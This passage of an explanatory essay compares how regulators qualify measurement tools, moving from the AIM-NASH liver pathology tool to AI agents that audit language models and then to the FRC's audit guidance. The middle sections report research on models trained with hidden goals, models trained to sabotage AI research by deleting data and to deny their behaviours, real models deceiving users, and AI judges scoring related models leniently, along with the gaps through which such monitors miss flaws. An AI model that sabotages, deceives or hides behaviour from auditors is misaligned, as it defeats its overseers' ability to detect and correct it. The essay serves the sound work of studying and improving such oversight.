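The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two sets of scores differ by 0.3 points on average, and would differ by 0.8 if someone shuffled one set at random. Kappa is then 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63. The table gives each group's agreement with the reference scores.

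| Feature | Pathologist with the tool | Tool alone | Unaided pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.297 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.414 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.645 |

The tool was clearly better than unaided pathologists at scoring inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which people disagree most. It made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis. The first two columns are nearly identical, so the pathologist's review added very little measurable accuracy, except perhaps for fibrosis. The review may be mainly useful for catching bad samples and other diseases, which these figures don't measure.

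PathAI had to show that pathologists using the tool were not meaningfully worse than unaided ones. EMA accepted a margin of 0.1, so the tool passed on a feature if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference stayed above −0.1. PathAI justified the margin partly by how much kappa varied between pairs of its own expert pathologists. For fibrosis the interval ran from −0.026 to 0.039, so the tool passed.

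The tool can pass the comparison more easily if the unaided pathologists do badly. In an earlier study of 607 samples, their kappa for inflammation was 0.402, almost the same as the tool's 0.412. In the main study, the tool's kappa barely changed but the pathologists' fell to 0.297, which accounts for the tool's apparent advantage. EMA questioned the drop and accepted PathAI's explanation that the main study was larger and more varied.

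EMA also pointed out that single pathologists were the wrong comparison, because the tool would replace a panel. PathAI therefore combined the unaided scores into a second panel and compared that with the reference panel. The tool did slightly worse than this second panel but stayed within the margin. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because it was exploratory and added after EMA's objection, but it addresses the more important question.

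The tool's greatest strength is its consistency. When PathAI ran it five times on the same images, the scores were identical. When laboratories at three sites scanned the same slides, the tool gave the same score 85 to 91 per cent of the time, while pairs of pathologists agreed 45 to 70 per cent of the time. PathAI aimed to show that agreement across sites was above 85 per cent, but succeeded only for ballooning. Pathologists who used the tool also agreed with each other almost perfectly, but this was largely because of the two-point rule, which meant they were mostly recording the same number.

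### Weaknesses in the evidence

The biggest gap EMA identified was in mild disease. Fewer than 1 per cent of cases in the main study had no inflammation, and fewer than 1 per cent had no fibrosis. The tool missed the 0.1 margin when separating patients with little or no fibrosis from the rest, because the confidence interval reached −0.129.

Many trials recruit patients with fibrosis at stage 2 or 3. Pathologists using the tool correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of these patients than unaided pathologists did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. A trial that used AIM-NASH would probably admit more eligible patients, but also more ineligible ones. EMA was unsure whether the tool's difficulty with particular fibrosis stages was systematic or due to chance.

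The tool can also display coloured overlays that show where it found each feature. PathAI had required the lower end of the confidence interval for each overlay's success rate to be at least 85 per cent, and the ballooning overlay fell just short, at 83 per cent. EMA wrote that the study could not formally count as successful, but it accepted the overlays because they only help the pathologist find places to look.

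All the validation data came from the United States, and EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future study. PathAI chose the pathologists for the reference panels partly based on their earlier work for the company, a weakness EMA does not raise. The ten pathologists whose scores trained the tool also came from PathAI's network. If people in that network share a habit, such as how they decide what counts as a ballooned cell, the tool could learn it and still match the reference scores. The same kind of common-cause error can affect a vendor's qualification kit in aviation.

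PathAI also applied the tool to finished trials, without pathologist review. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the tool found a statistically significant benefit that the original pathologist's scores had not. In a trial of semaglutide, it found smaller effects at the lower doses than the original scores had shown. For resmetirom, it reached the same overall conclusion as the pathologists. EMA found this reassuring because the changes went in both directions. But nobody knows the correct result of these trials, so a clearer effect under the tool's scores doesn't show that those scores were more accurate.

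### A frozen model that can still become less accurate

PathAI has frozen the model, so it does not learn from new slides. EMA's qualification covers only this version. A major change, such as adding a lot of new training data, might require requalification. PathAI has made several small changes, which it classed as low-risk, and justified some of them by rerunning the tool on a limited number of slides.

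EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. Instead, if a company's trials relied on AIM-NASH, the company must document every change to the tool, however small, when it applies to market the drug. Similarly, an avionics company has to declare a qualified tool again for each new project. EMA was also concerned that small changes might add up, and suggested that PathAI discuss requalification if several accumulate.

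A frozen model can still lose accuracy if the slides change, for example because laboratories use a different stain or trials recruit different patients. In the earlier study, the tool's fibrosis scores were less consistent on slides from one trial, and PathAI attributed this to stains that had faded over several years. The company plans to compare the tool's scores in new trials with those of expert panels, and to investigate any large shift. EMA supports the plan but warns that it may not cover every way accuracy can decline, and that researchers have not yet found a satisfactory way to manage the problem.

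The American decision appears to rest on the same kind of evidence. FDA says that pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. According to Reuters, any drug developer may now use AIM-NASH within the qualified context of use. This approval is broader than tool qualification in aviation, which gives credit for one airborne system at a time. A broader approval is easier to justify here because MASH trials all use much the same scoring system and slides.

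### The FDA's framework for other AI models

PathAI (2025) reports that AIM-NASH went through the FDA's programme for qualifying biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a more general approach for AI models that produce information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and internal uses, such as drafting documents, that do not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

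The framework is a draft. Davies (2026) described it that way in February in The Pharma Letter, a drug-industry news site, and the US health department's website still lists FDA's guidance as a draft. Even a final version would be a recommendation that companies could depart from, much like the advisory circular that recognises DO-178C.

The central idea is credibility, which means evidence-based trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The amount of evidence should match the model's risk, which depends on how strongly its output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The table applies the seven steps to an imaginary trial in which AIM-NASH measures whether a new drug reduces fibrosis.

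| Step | In the imaginary trial |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which patients' fibrosis has improved by at least one stage after a year? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The tool scores every slide, and one pathologist reviews the scores |
| 3. Assess the risk | Influence is high because the tool's score usually stands; the consequences are serious because the result could decide whether the drug is approved |
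| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Compare the tool with expert panels on slides from earlier trials, and set the acceptable margin in advance |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Freeze the model and score the slides |
| 6. Document the results | Report any departures from the plan, such as leaving out blurred images |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Accept it, gather more evidence or reduce its influence |

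If the results at step 7 were disappointing, the company could bring back the expert panel and use the tool only to flag slides for a second look. A wrong decision about the drug would have the same consequences, but the tool would influence the decision less, so weaker evidence might be enough. The two parts of the FDA's risk assessment correspond roughly to the two factors that determine a tool's qualification level in aviation. But the FDA has no table that converts them into a fixed list of objectives, so the company and the agency have to work out the details for each case.

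Thinking through the consequences of scoring errors also shows which ones the plan should look for. Suppose fibrosis truly improves in 25 per cent of patients on the drug and 10 per cent of those on a placebo. The scoring detects 80 per cent of real improvements and wrongly reports improvement in 10 per cent of patients who have not improved. The trial will then report improvement in 27.5 per cent of patients on the drug and 17 per cent on the placebo. The apparent benefit shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.5, so the trial might miss an effective drug.

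An error that depends on the treatment is more dangerous. Suppose the drug does nothing for fibrosis, so that 10 per cent of patients improve in both groups, but it changes how the tissue looks and doubles the rate of false improvements. The trial will show improvement in 26 per cent of patients on the drug and 17 per cent on the placebo, a false benefit of 9 percentage points. Average accuracy across all the slides could easily hide this. EMA looked at slides from before and after treatment in two of the three trials and found similar accuracy in both, but that can't rule out a problem with a new drug that affects tissue differently.

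### Measured accuracy instead of conformity

Under DO-330, a coverage analyser that wrongly reports full coverage has violated one of its requirements. AIM-NASH's scores differ from the reference on a large share of slides, but it still qualified because its requirement concerned how often it disagreed with experts across a representative sample.

Much of the rest is similar. The context of use serves the same purpose as the Tool Operational Requirements, and the named scanner is part of the tool's environment. Both schemes fix the tool's version and call for new evidence after an important change. But EMA examined the training data, the design of the networks and the qualifications of the people who labelled the slides, whereas TQL-5 allows a tool to be treated as a black box. That information helps a regulator judge where a statistical result might stop holding, for example because the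 training data included few cases of mild disease.

This approach was workable partly because PathAI could compare the tool with expert readings. The experts often disagreed, but their disagreement helped set the standard by providing a basis for deciding how much error was tolerable. Pathologists have also used essentially the same scoring system since 2005, so slides from old trials were still useful, and drug companies had kept thousands of them.

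A slide also stays the same while someone examines it, and the tissue can't react to being tested. PathAI could therefore give the same slides to a panel, to unaided pathologists and to the tool, scan them again on another day, and attribute any difference in the scores to the readers or the equipment. Good results on stored slides are reasonable evidence of how the tool will perform in the next trial, as long as the patients, drug and laboratories are similar enough to those in earlier trials.

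## AI agents that audit AI models

AIM-NASH scores slides that already exist, but an AI agent that audits a language model has to create its own evidence by talking with the model and deciding what to ask next. If the agent never raises a subject that would reveal a problem, the transcripts will contain no evidence of that problem.

Auditors use language models as judges and as auditing agents. A judge reads the transcript of a conversation and scores it against written criteria. An auditing agent questions the model under test (the target), follows up on what it finds and, in some versions, writes a report.

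Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has used an auditing agent named Petri to look for tendencies such as deception in every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that Anthropic had released version 3.0 and passed development to a nonprofit. Anthropic wanted people to see the results as neutral. The move helps, although the models that do the questioning and grading still mostly come from AI companies.

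### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that does bookkeeping will admit its own mistakes. The auditor writes a short instruction, called a seed, to create a scenario in which the model pays a month's invoices, one payment goes to the wrong supplier, and the user then asks for a summary of the work.

The table shows the next steps as Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes them, plus a realism check from a later version and a final report that Anthropic's internal version produces.

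| Step | In the bookkeeping audit | Does a person check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the seed | The instruction above | Yes |
| The agent invents a setting | It makes up a company, its invoices and its accounting software | No |
| Another model checks the agent's messages for realism | It sends back a message that no real bookkeeper would write | No |
| The agent holds the conversation | It plays both the user and the software, and can go back and try another approach | No |
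| The judge grades the transcript | It quotes the important passages, then gives scores from 1 to 10 on scales such as "user deception" | Not for most transcripts |
| A person reads some transcripts | The auditor opens those with the highest scores | Yes, for those transcripts |
| A model summarises the whole audit | It writes a report, with average scores | Somebody reads the report, but does not compare it with every transcript |

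The realism check is there because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, as Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains.

A mistake in any of the unchecked steps can lead the audit to report no problem. If the agent is simulating accounting software and leaves out a payment to the wrong supplier, the target has no error to disclose, and the judge correctly reports no deception. Anthropic warns that agents may simulate complicated software badly. When it tried Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the model confused its role with the target's in about 10 per cent of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30 per cent.

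An auditor who opens only the highest-scoring transcripts will not find what the judge missed, just as an engineer who follows up only the gaps a tool reports will not find the ones it missed. Anthropic recommends reading a representative sample of transcripts by hand.

Petri also has rules for when one of its models fails. According to the version 3.0 change log from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit now in charge of Petri, the software approves the agent's message if the realism model refuses to answer or returns something unreadable. If the judge refuses to grade a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript without a score. Both rules stop one refusal from ruining a long run. But an average of the scores will leave out the ungraded transcripts, which are probably not a random sample, because models tend to refuse when the content is disturbing.

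A new version of an auditing tool can also change the results. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seeds to make them more realistic, and several targets then scored lower on taking drastic action without being asked. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers found that the likely explanation was that opportunities for such action now came later and were less obvious, so some targets missed them. An auditor who tested last year's model with the old seeds and this year's with the new ones could easily have mistaken the effect of the new seeds for an improvement in the model.

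### How many planted flaws the agents find

To measure how often an auditor misses something, researchers train a model to have a known flaw and ask an auditor who doesn't know the flaw to look for it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced a version of this test with four teams of human researchers, three of which found the model's hidden goal. Researchers can repeat the test with an AI agent as many times as they like because the agent can start afresh, while people can take it only once because they then know the answer.

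Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested three agents. The investigator replayed the game the human teams had played, using tools to chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal calculations. The evaluation agent wrote tests for a behaviour researchers had named, and succeeded if its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for anything worrying, and produced transcripts for a person to review.

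In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection. They planted 14 behaviours in a model made by Meta. One version always flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two ways of training the model not to admit to the behaviour, which made 56 models.

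Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, as their investigator. After a fixed amount of work, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any were right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and each of 13 sets of tools.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested something closer to a real audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two without that training. Petri examined all five with the settings Anthropic uses before a release. A researcher who normally does this job then had two hours to decide from the results which models were saboteurs.

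| Auditor | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, one run | Find the hidden goal of one model | Found in 13% of runs |
| Investigator agents, findings pooled | The same | Found in 42% of attempts |
| Evaluation agent | Tell models with a named behaviour from models without it | Correct in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Find ten planted behaviours | Found 7 |
| AuditBench agent, chat only | Find one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models | Found in 35.5% of runs |
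| AuditBench agent, best extra tool | The same | Found in 58.0% of runs |
| Petri without a person | Pick out three saboteurs from five models | Found 1 |
| Petri with a person | The same | Found all 3, and flagged neither of the others |

The evaluation agent had the easiest job and did best because somebody had already told it what to look for. An auditor who has to discover the problem has the same task as the investigator agent, which tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling findings from many runs helped, but the investigator still failed more often than not.

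The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It found a habit of agreeing with users, even when they were wrong, in only 17 of 64. For one of the models sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Repeating an audit five times would almost certainly find the first of these flaws but would probably miss the last.

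### A better tool can make an audit worse

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their agent summaries and transcripts from Petri, as well as the ability to chat. The agent then found the habit of agreeing with users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. It relied on Petri's findings and spent less effort on its own questions.

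In another case, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described a model that becomes more and more excitable as a conversation goes on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

An agent's miss rate depends on which other tools are available to it, so qualifying each part separately would not qualify the whole system. This problem does not arise with a coverage analyser, which gives the same report whatever other software the engineer has. An agent's qualification would have to list every tool available to it, much as EMA's qualification of AIM-NASH names the scanner.

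The test with the saboteurs also showed that evidence can be lost after the judge has scored it. Two of the three saboteur models produced incriminating transcripts, some of which stated outright an intent to do harm. The judge almost always scored these transcripts correctly, but the final report left them out, and they barely moved the average scores because there were thousands of other transcripts. The person caught both models by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

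Treutlein and colleagues add that the scores alone would have exposed all three sabotaging models if the two harmless models had behaved as well as the commercially available version of Claude. Both harmless models had received extra training and showed a good deal of erratic behaviour. This is a point in the agent's favour, but an auditor cannot rely on having such a well-behaved model for comparison.

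### False alarms and small samples

There is much less evidence on false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound one. The scoring is also generous, since an agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full credit. One of the tools alters the target's internal calculations to make it more honest, and targets altered this way often reported faults they did not have. The agent wasted time on these false leads and found the real behaviour in only 22.3 per cent of runs.

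How reliable an agent's report is depends on both error rates. If 50 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and the agent finds 58 per cent of the flaws but wrongly flags 1 sound model in 10, it will correctly flag 29 models and wrongly flag 95. Fewer than a quarter of its flags will be correct. It will pass the other 876 models, of which 21 are flawed. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to 2.4 per cent, which is useful but not enough to clear a model.

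If the flaws resemble those in the hardest quarter of AuditBench, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, a pass would lower the chance of a flaw only from 5 per cent to about 4.4 per cent.

The samples are also small. AuditBench tested each set of tools in 896 runs, but these covered only 14 behaviours, and repeated runs on the same behaviour are weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new one. Even an agent that found all 14 every time could have a miss rate of up to 19 per cent on other behaviours of the same sort, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. For an agent that caught all three saboteurs, the miss rate could be as high as 63 per cent. A company testing whether a language model can find missing avionics tests could fairly easily plant 300 separate gaps, whereas researchers must design each new behaviour here, train it into a model and confirm that the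 training worked.

### Why natural flaws may be different

There are several reasons to doubt that flaws planted in AI models are about as hard to find as natural ones, and while some suggest that planted flaws are easier to find, others suggest that they are harder.

The most direct evidence comes from AuditBench itself. Its four groups of models had the same 14 planted behaviours and differed only in training, yet the average success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent in the easiest group to 22.2 per cent in the hardest. The best tools gained most of their advantage on models trained on documents. In the hardest group, made from example conversations, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Since the method of planting a behaviour can more than halve the success rate, it is difficult to predict the rate for a flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri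 and colleagues make the same point and advise testing tools on many kinds of model.

Planted flaws may make audits too easy. Researchers add them through brief extra training on one subject, which can leave a compact trace inside the model that some tools detect. A natural flaw may instead have emerged gradually from millions of unrelated examples. Researchers also start with a one-sentence description of the planted behaviour, so a grader can check an auditor's guess against it. Natural flaws come with no such description, and auditors may disagree about whether what they have found is a flaw.

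The AuditBench tests may also be too hard, because the models were specially trained not to admit to their behaviour, while many ordinary faults are in plain view. Anthropic's agents and Petri have both found faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards spiritual themes. Petri's first trial covered 14 models from several companies and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates, mostly in extreme simulated situations. These results show that the agents can detect real flaws, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many other flaws those models had.

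The people who build the tool also overlap with those who build the test. Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to improve its investigator and to score it, and acknowledges that this may make the result unrepresentative. AuditBench used 12 of its 56 models to develop the tools, and at least some of these also count towards the results. One version of Claude wrote the conversations that planted many of the behaviours, and another did the investigating. The agent could therefore find these flaws easier to recognise than flaws from another source, which is the same weakness as in a vendor's qualification kit.

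PathAI had an easier task because its archive of slides came from patients with real disease. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an archive of models later found to have serious natural flaws, each saved as it was before anyone noticed the flaw. Companies could start one now, and even twenty well-documented cases would help to show whether success at finding planted flaws predicts success at finding natural ones.

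### How far the judges agree

When Petri's developers had the same judge score transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. AIM-NASH gave identical scores each time it graded the same images. Anthropic regards some variation as useful in exploratory work, because a judge that always gave the same score would always overlook the same transcripts. Most auditors would want steadier scores, or an average over several gradings, for a result that decides whether a model goes on sale.

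The judges also score differently. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and often underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5, also from OpenAI, scored three OpenAI targets, including itself, more leniently than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. Anthropic published no comparable figure for how well any of the judges agreed with people. This is the most important number missing from the literature on Petri, and one of the easier ones to obtain, since people would only need to grade a few hundred transcripts without seeing the judge's scores.

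GPT-5's leniency fits a wider pattern. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had 9 models judge 39 other models' answers to exam questions, without giving the judges an answer key. They separately measured how similar each pair of models was, based on how much more their answers, including their mistakes, matched than their accuracy alone would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

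AI judges' tendency to give higher scores to models similar to themselves is partly legitimate, because a good judge resembles a good model and ought to score it highly. But when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, correlations of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained between similarity and score. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51.

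A judge can produce this bias without favouritism, because a judge that shares a false belief with its target will mark the target's wrong answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share such errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. In both studies, better models made more similar errors.

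### What a panel of judges is worth

The obvious remedy is to use several judges, but how much this helps depends on how often they make the same errors. Under a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Nine judges are therefore equivalent to nine independent judges when r is 0, but to only one when r is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 on a panel of nine models. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

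Using judges from different companies does not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) tested leading models on judging which of two answers was better. Errors by judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Six leading judges were worth only 1.88 independent votes. Adding five freely downloadable models raised this to 3.83 because they made different kinds of mistakes, even though they were less accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the gain was smaller, from 1.96 to 3.11.

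A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

In an audit, unlike a quiz, the auditor can have a person read every transcript that at least one judge flags, instead of counting votes. Disagreement between judges then creates more reading for that person, but the method misses only what every judge misses. It would still have failed on some of those 51 items, and these shared misses are what matter for a DO-330 applicant who has to show that one error cannot affect both tools.

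These measurements come from exam questions, labelled sentences and pairs of answers, and nobody seems to have published the same figures for audit transcripts. They may also overstate the problem a little, because if the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same mistake.

### Measuring instruments that went wrong in use

Wrong answer keys are fairly common. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for years to compare their models. A program, not a language model, grades each solution by running tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about one in six of the full set.

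OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in leading models' training data. This exposure raised scores while the faulty tests lowered them, so no fixed adjustment could correct a published score. Companies had been quoting results to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, but OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

A measurement tool can also reach the limit of what it can measure. METR, an American nonprofit, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it warned that its current tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. In June it published three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that the figures were not robust. METR deserves credit for publishing all three, because a reader who saw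 only one plausible number would have had no reason to question it.

According to Anthropic's automation index, published in September, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. No one has shown that the figure is wrong, and a rise that steep is unlikely to come entirely from a biased rater. But the rater and the subject belong to the same model family, and given the results on models judging related models, I would not put much weight on the exact percentage. Anthropic could estimate the error by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

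## What audit rules require of auditors' AI tools

An auditor who uses an AI agent to audit a language model must decide how much to trust a report that finds nothing wrong. Financial auditors, who check companies' accounts for serious errors, must make the same decision about their software. The largest British audit firms approve tools through formal processes they call certification, and their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has examined these processes.

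The main difference from aviation is that an audit firm certifies its own tools. The regulator may look at the evidence later, when it inspects the firm or one of its audits, whereas an aviation authority accepts the evidence for a tool as part of approving a particular system. The British quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, requires firms to obtain or develop appropriate technology, maintain it and use it properly. The FRC points out that the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the quality of the audit.

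### How the six largest firms certify their tools

For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC asked BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC in 2024 how they certified the automated tools they use to assess risk or gather evidence. Many of these tools do conventional data analysis, such as listing every sale that a company recorded before the goods left its warehouse.

All six firms test whether a tool works as intended. They may compare its output with the expected output, or review its code. For the sales tool, a tester could supply a file in which 20 sales have the wrong date and check whether the tool lists exactly those 20. This is much like testing a coverage analyser on programs whose coverage is already known.

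The people who sign off typically include the tool's owner, the business, and the methodology team, which decides how the firm carries out its audits. If an audit team writes a tool for a single client, the team itself usually certifies the tool and keeps a completed form in the audit file. The FRC found that the wording of some of these forms made them look optional.

The review also found more serious gaps.

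| What the FRC found | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Most firms used the same certification process whatever the tool's risk | The tools that auditors rely on most get no extra scrutiny |
| Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form | Approvers at the other firms may not have considered them |
| No firm formally measured how its tools affected audit quality | A tool could miss errors for years without anyone noticing |
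| Firms mostly relied on a tool's owner to notice when it needed recertification | An owner may not realise that a small update has changed the results |
| Some firms had never formally certified tools that predated the process | The evidence for these tools may be less formal |
| Existing processes did not fully cover the risks of AI | Nobody may have asked what data a model learned from, or whether its output is biased |

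The first gap is the largest departure from aviation. Some audit firms do exempt a tool from central certification, but only because few teams use it. The number of teams is a poor measure of risk, since a tool that one team uses to audit a large bank could do more harm than one that fifty teams use on small companies.

Firms counted how many teams used their most popular tools, mainly to manage software licences. The FRC wants them to also measure the tools' effect on audits, which would be more than aviation has published about its qualified tools. Two firms ask each tool's owner to confirm every year that nothing important has changed, and one recertifies every tool at least every three years.

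The review is better evidence of the firms' procedures than of their tools' accuracy, because the FRC relied on the firms' answers, their documents and a small sample of tools, and reported no error rates. The findings also date from 2024, when firms used generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots. But firms were already starting to use machine learning to pick out unusual transactions, so the FRC urged them to update their certification processes as soon as possible.

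### What a false alarm can reveal

The regulator published guidance on AI alongside the review. It said that AI tools were coming into use in some audits and that it wanted to clarify what firms should document (FRC, 2025). The guidance is not binding, and inspectors still assess firms only against the existing standards.

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an imaginary firm that uses AI to look for fraud in a retailer's journals, the entries that record transactions in its accounts. The model picks out entries that are unusual for that retailer, so it may miss an improper entry that somebody makes every week. The firm therefore also runs fixed rules, such as one that flags any entry linking two accounts that its experts consider an odd combination.

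The firm also requires the tool to show which features made an entry look unusual. Suppose that nearly all late-night entries described as "supplier refund" are for about £50, and the tool flags a few that are for £5,000. The auditors investigate and find that £5,000 is the correct amount. If supplier refunds are generally about £5,000, the £50 entries are the suspicious ones, and the tool has passed them all. A less careful team would miss this by dismissing the flags as false alarms.

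In the FRC's version, the auditors investigate the entries that the tool passed and find genuine transactions with the wrong description. They discover the problem because the firm's rules require them to understand why each flag was reasonable and to watch for signs that the tool is sorting entries badly. An auditor of an AI model could investigate a judge's false alarms in the same way. This works only if the tool's error about what is normal also causes some false alarms, because a tool that only misses fraud gives the auditors nothing to follow up.

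The firm keeps most of its evidence about the tool centrally, including why it is confident the tool works and the main steps in certifying it. The audit file records the version, the data or prompts the team entered, and how the team used the results. A firm that buys a tool may be unable to get all this information, so the FRC allows it to rely on independent assurance. If the vendor updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. Aviation is stricter, because an applicant earns credit only for an exact version.

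The FRC also suggests that a firm may need to document less about a language model that researches a company if the auditors check all its output against the sources it cites. This condition is weaker than aviation's rule on verified output, because checking the citations will expose an invented lawsuit but not a real one the model left out.

### Two tools and two amounts of trust

The FRC followed with a longer document on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. According to *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026), an article from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, the document was the first guidance from any audit regulator specifically on these technologies.

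Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, much as aviation and medicines regulators do. How much confidence the firm needs depends on how auditors will rely on the output. It can get that confidence from the tool's design, certification, staff training and human review, and more of one can justify less of another. For example, if a tool does consistently well in tests, lighter human review may be enough.

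Testing should cover ordinary cases, extreme cases, known weaknesses of the model and a varied set of other cases, because it is hard to predict where a language model will do badly. Firms usually cannot examine a vendor's training data. The FRC does not regard this as a reason to reject the model, but the firm may have to test more. Central testing is less informative if auditors write their own prompts, since nobody can test those prompts in advance.

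The FRC illustrates the approach with two imaginary tools.

| | Summary of board minutes | Selection of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Summarises the minutes and points out what may matter to the auditor | Scores each sales contract for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly |
| What people still do | Read all the minutes themselves | Test the contracts with high scores |
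| Who would notice an omission | The auditor who reads the minutes | Possibly nobody, since no one checks the scores contract by contract |
| Effect on certification | The firm can tolerate more errors | The tool's results in testing carry much more weight |

The first tool saves less work than it might seem to, because the auditor still has to read everything. The imaginary firm considered a more complicated tool that would remove the need for this reading, but doubted that current models were reliable enough. Under aviation's rules, the summary tool might not need qualification, as long as the auditor reads the minutes carefully. But an auditor who has already seen a fluent summary may only skim them, which is why the FRC wants firms to train staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

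The second tool is closer to an AI audit agent. A language model checks each contract for warning signs, such as a right to a refund, and a conventional program adds up the points. Suppose a refund right scores 2, a payment that depends on future events scores 3, and the auditors test every contract that scores at least 4. A contract with both features scores 5, so they test it. If the model misses the refund right because it is labeled a "return credit" in the contract, the score falls to 3, which is below the threshold for testing.

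The firm can lower the threshold to allow for such mistakes. With a threshold of 3 points, the auditors would test this contract, along with others that may be harmless. But if the model misses both features, the contract scores 0, and no useful threshold would select it for testing. To choose a threshold, the firm needs to know how often the model misses each feature and how often it misses several in the same contract.

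The model can also refer uncertain cases to a person, and the imaginary firm tests this with deliberately ambiguous contracts. But the FRC warns that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and the model will not refer those mistakes to a person.

### When a less accurate check finds more

Expecting the contract tool to find every problem would be unfair, because auditors using the old method test only a sample of contracts and leave many unread. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find serious misstatements.

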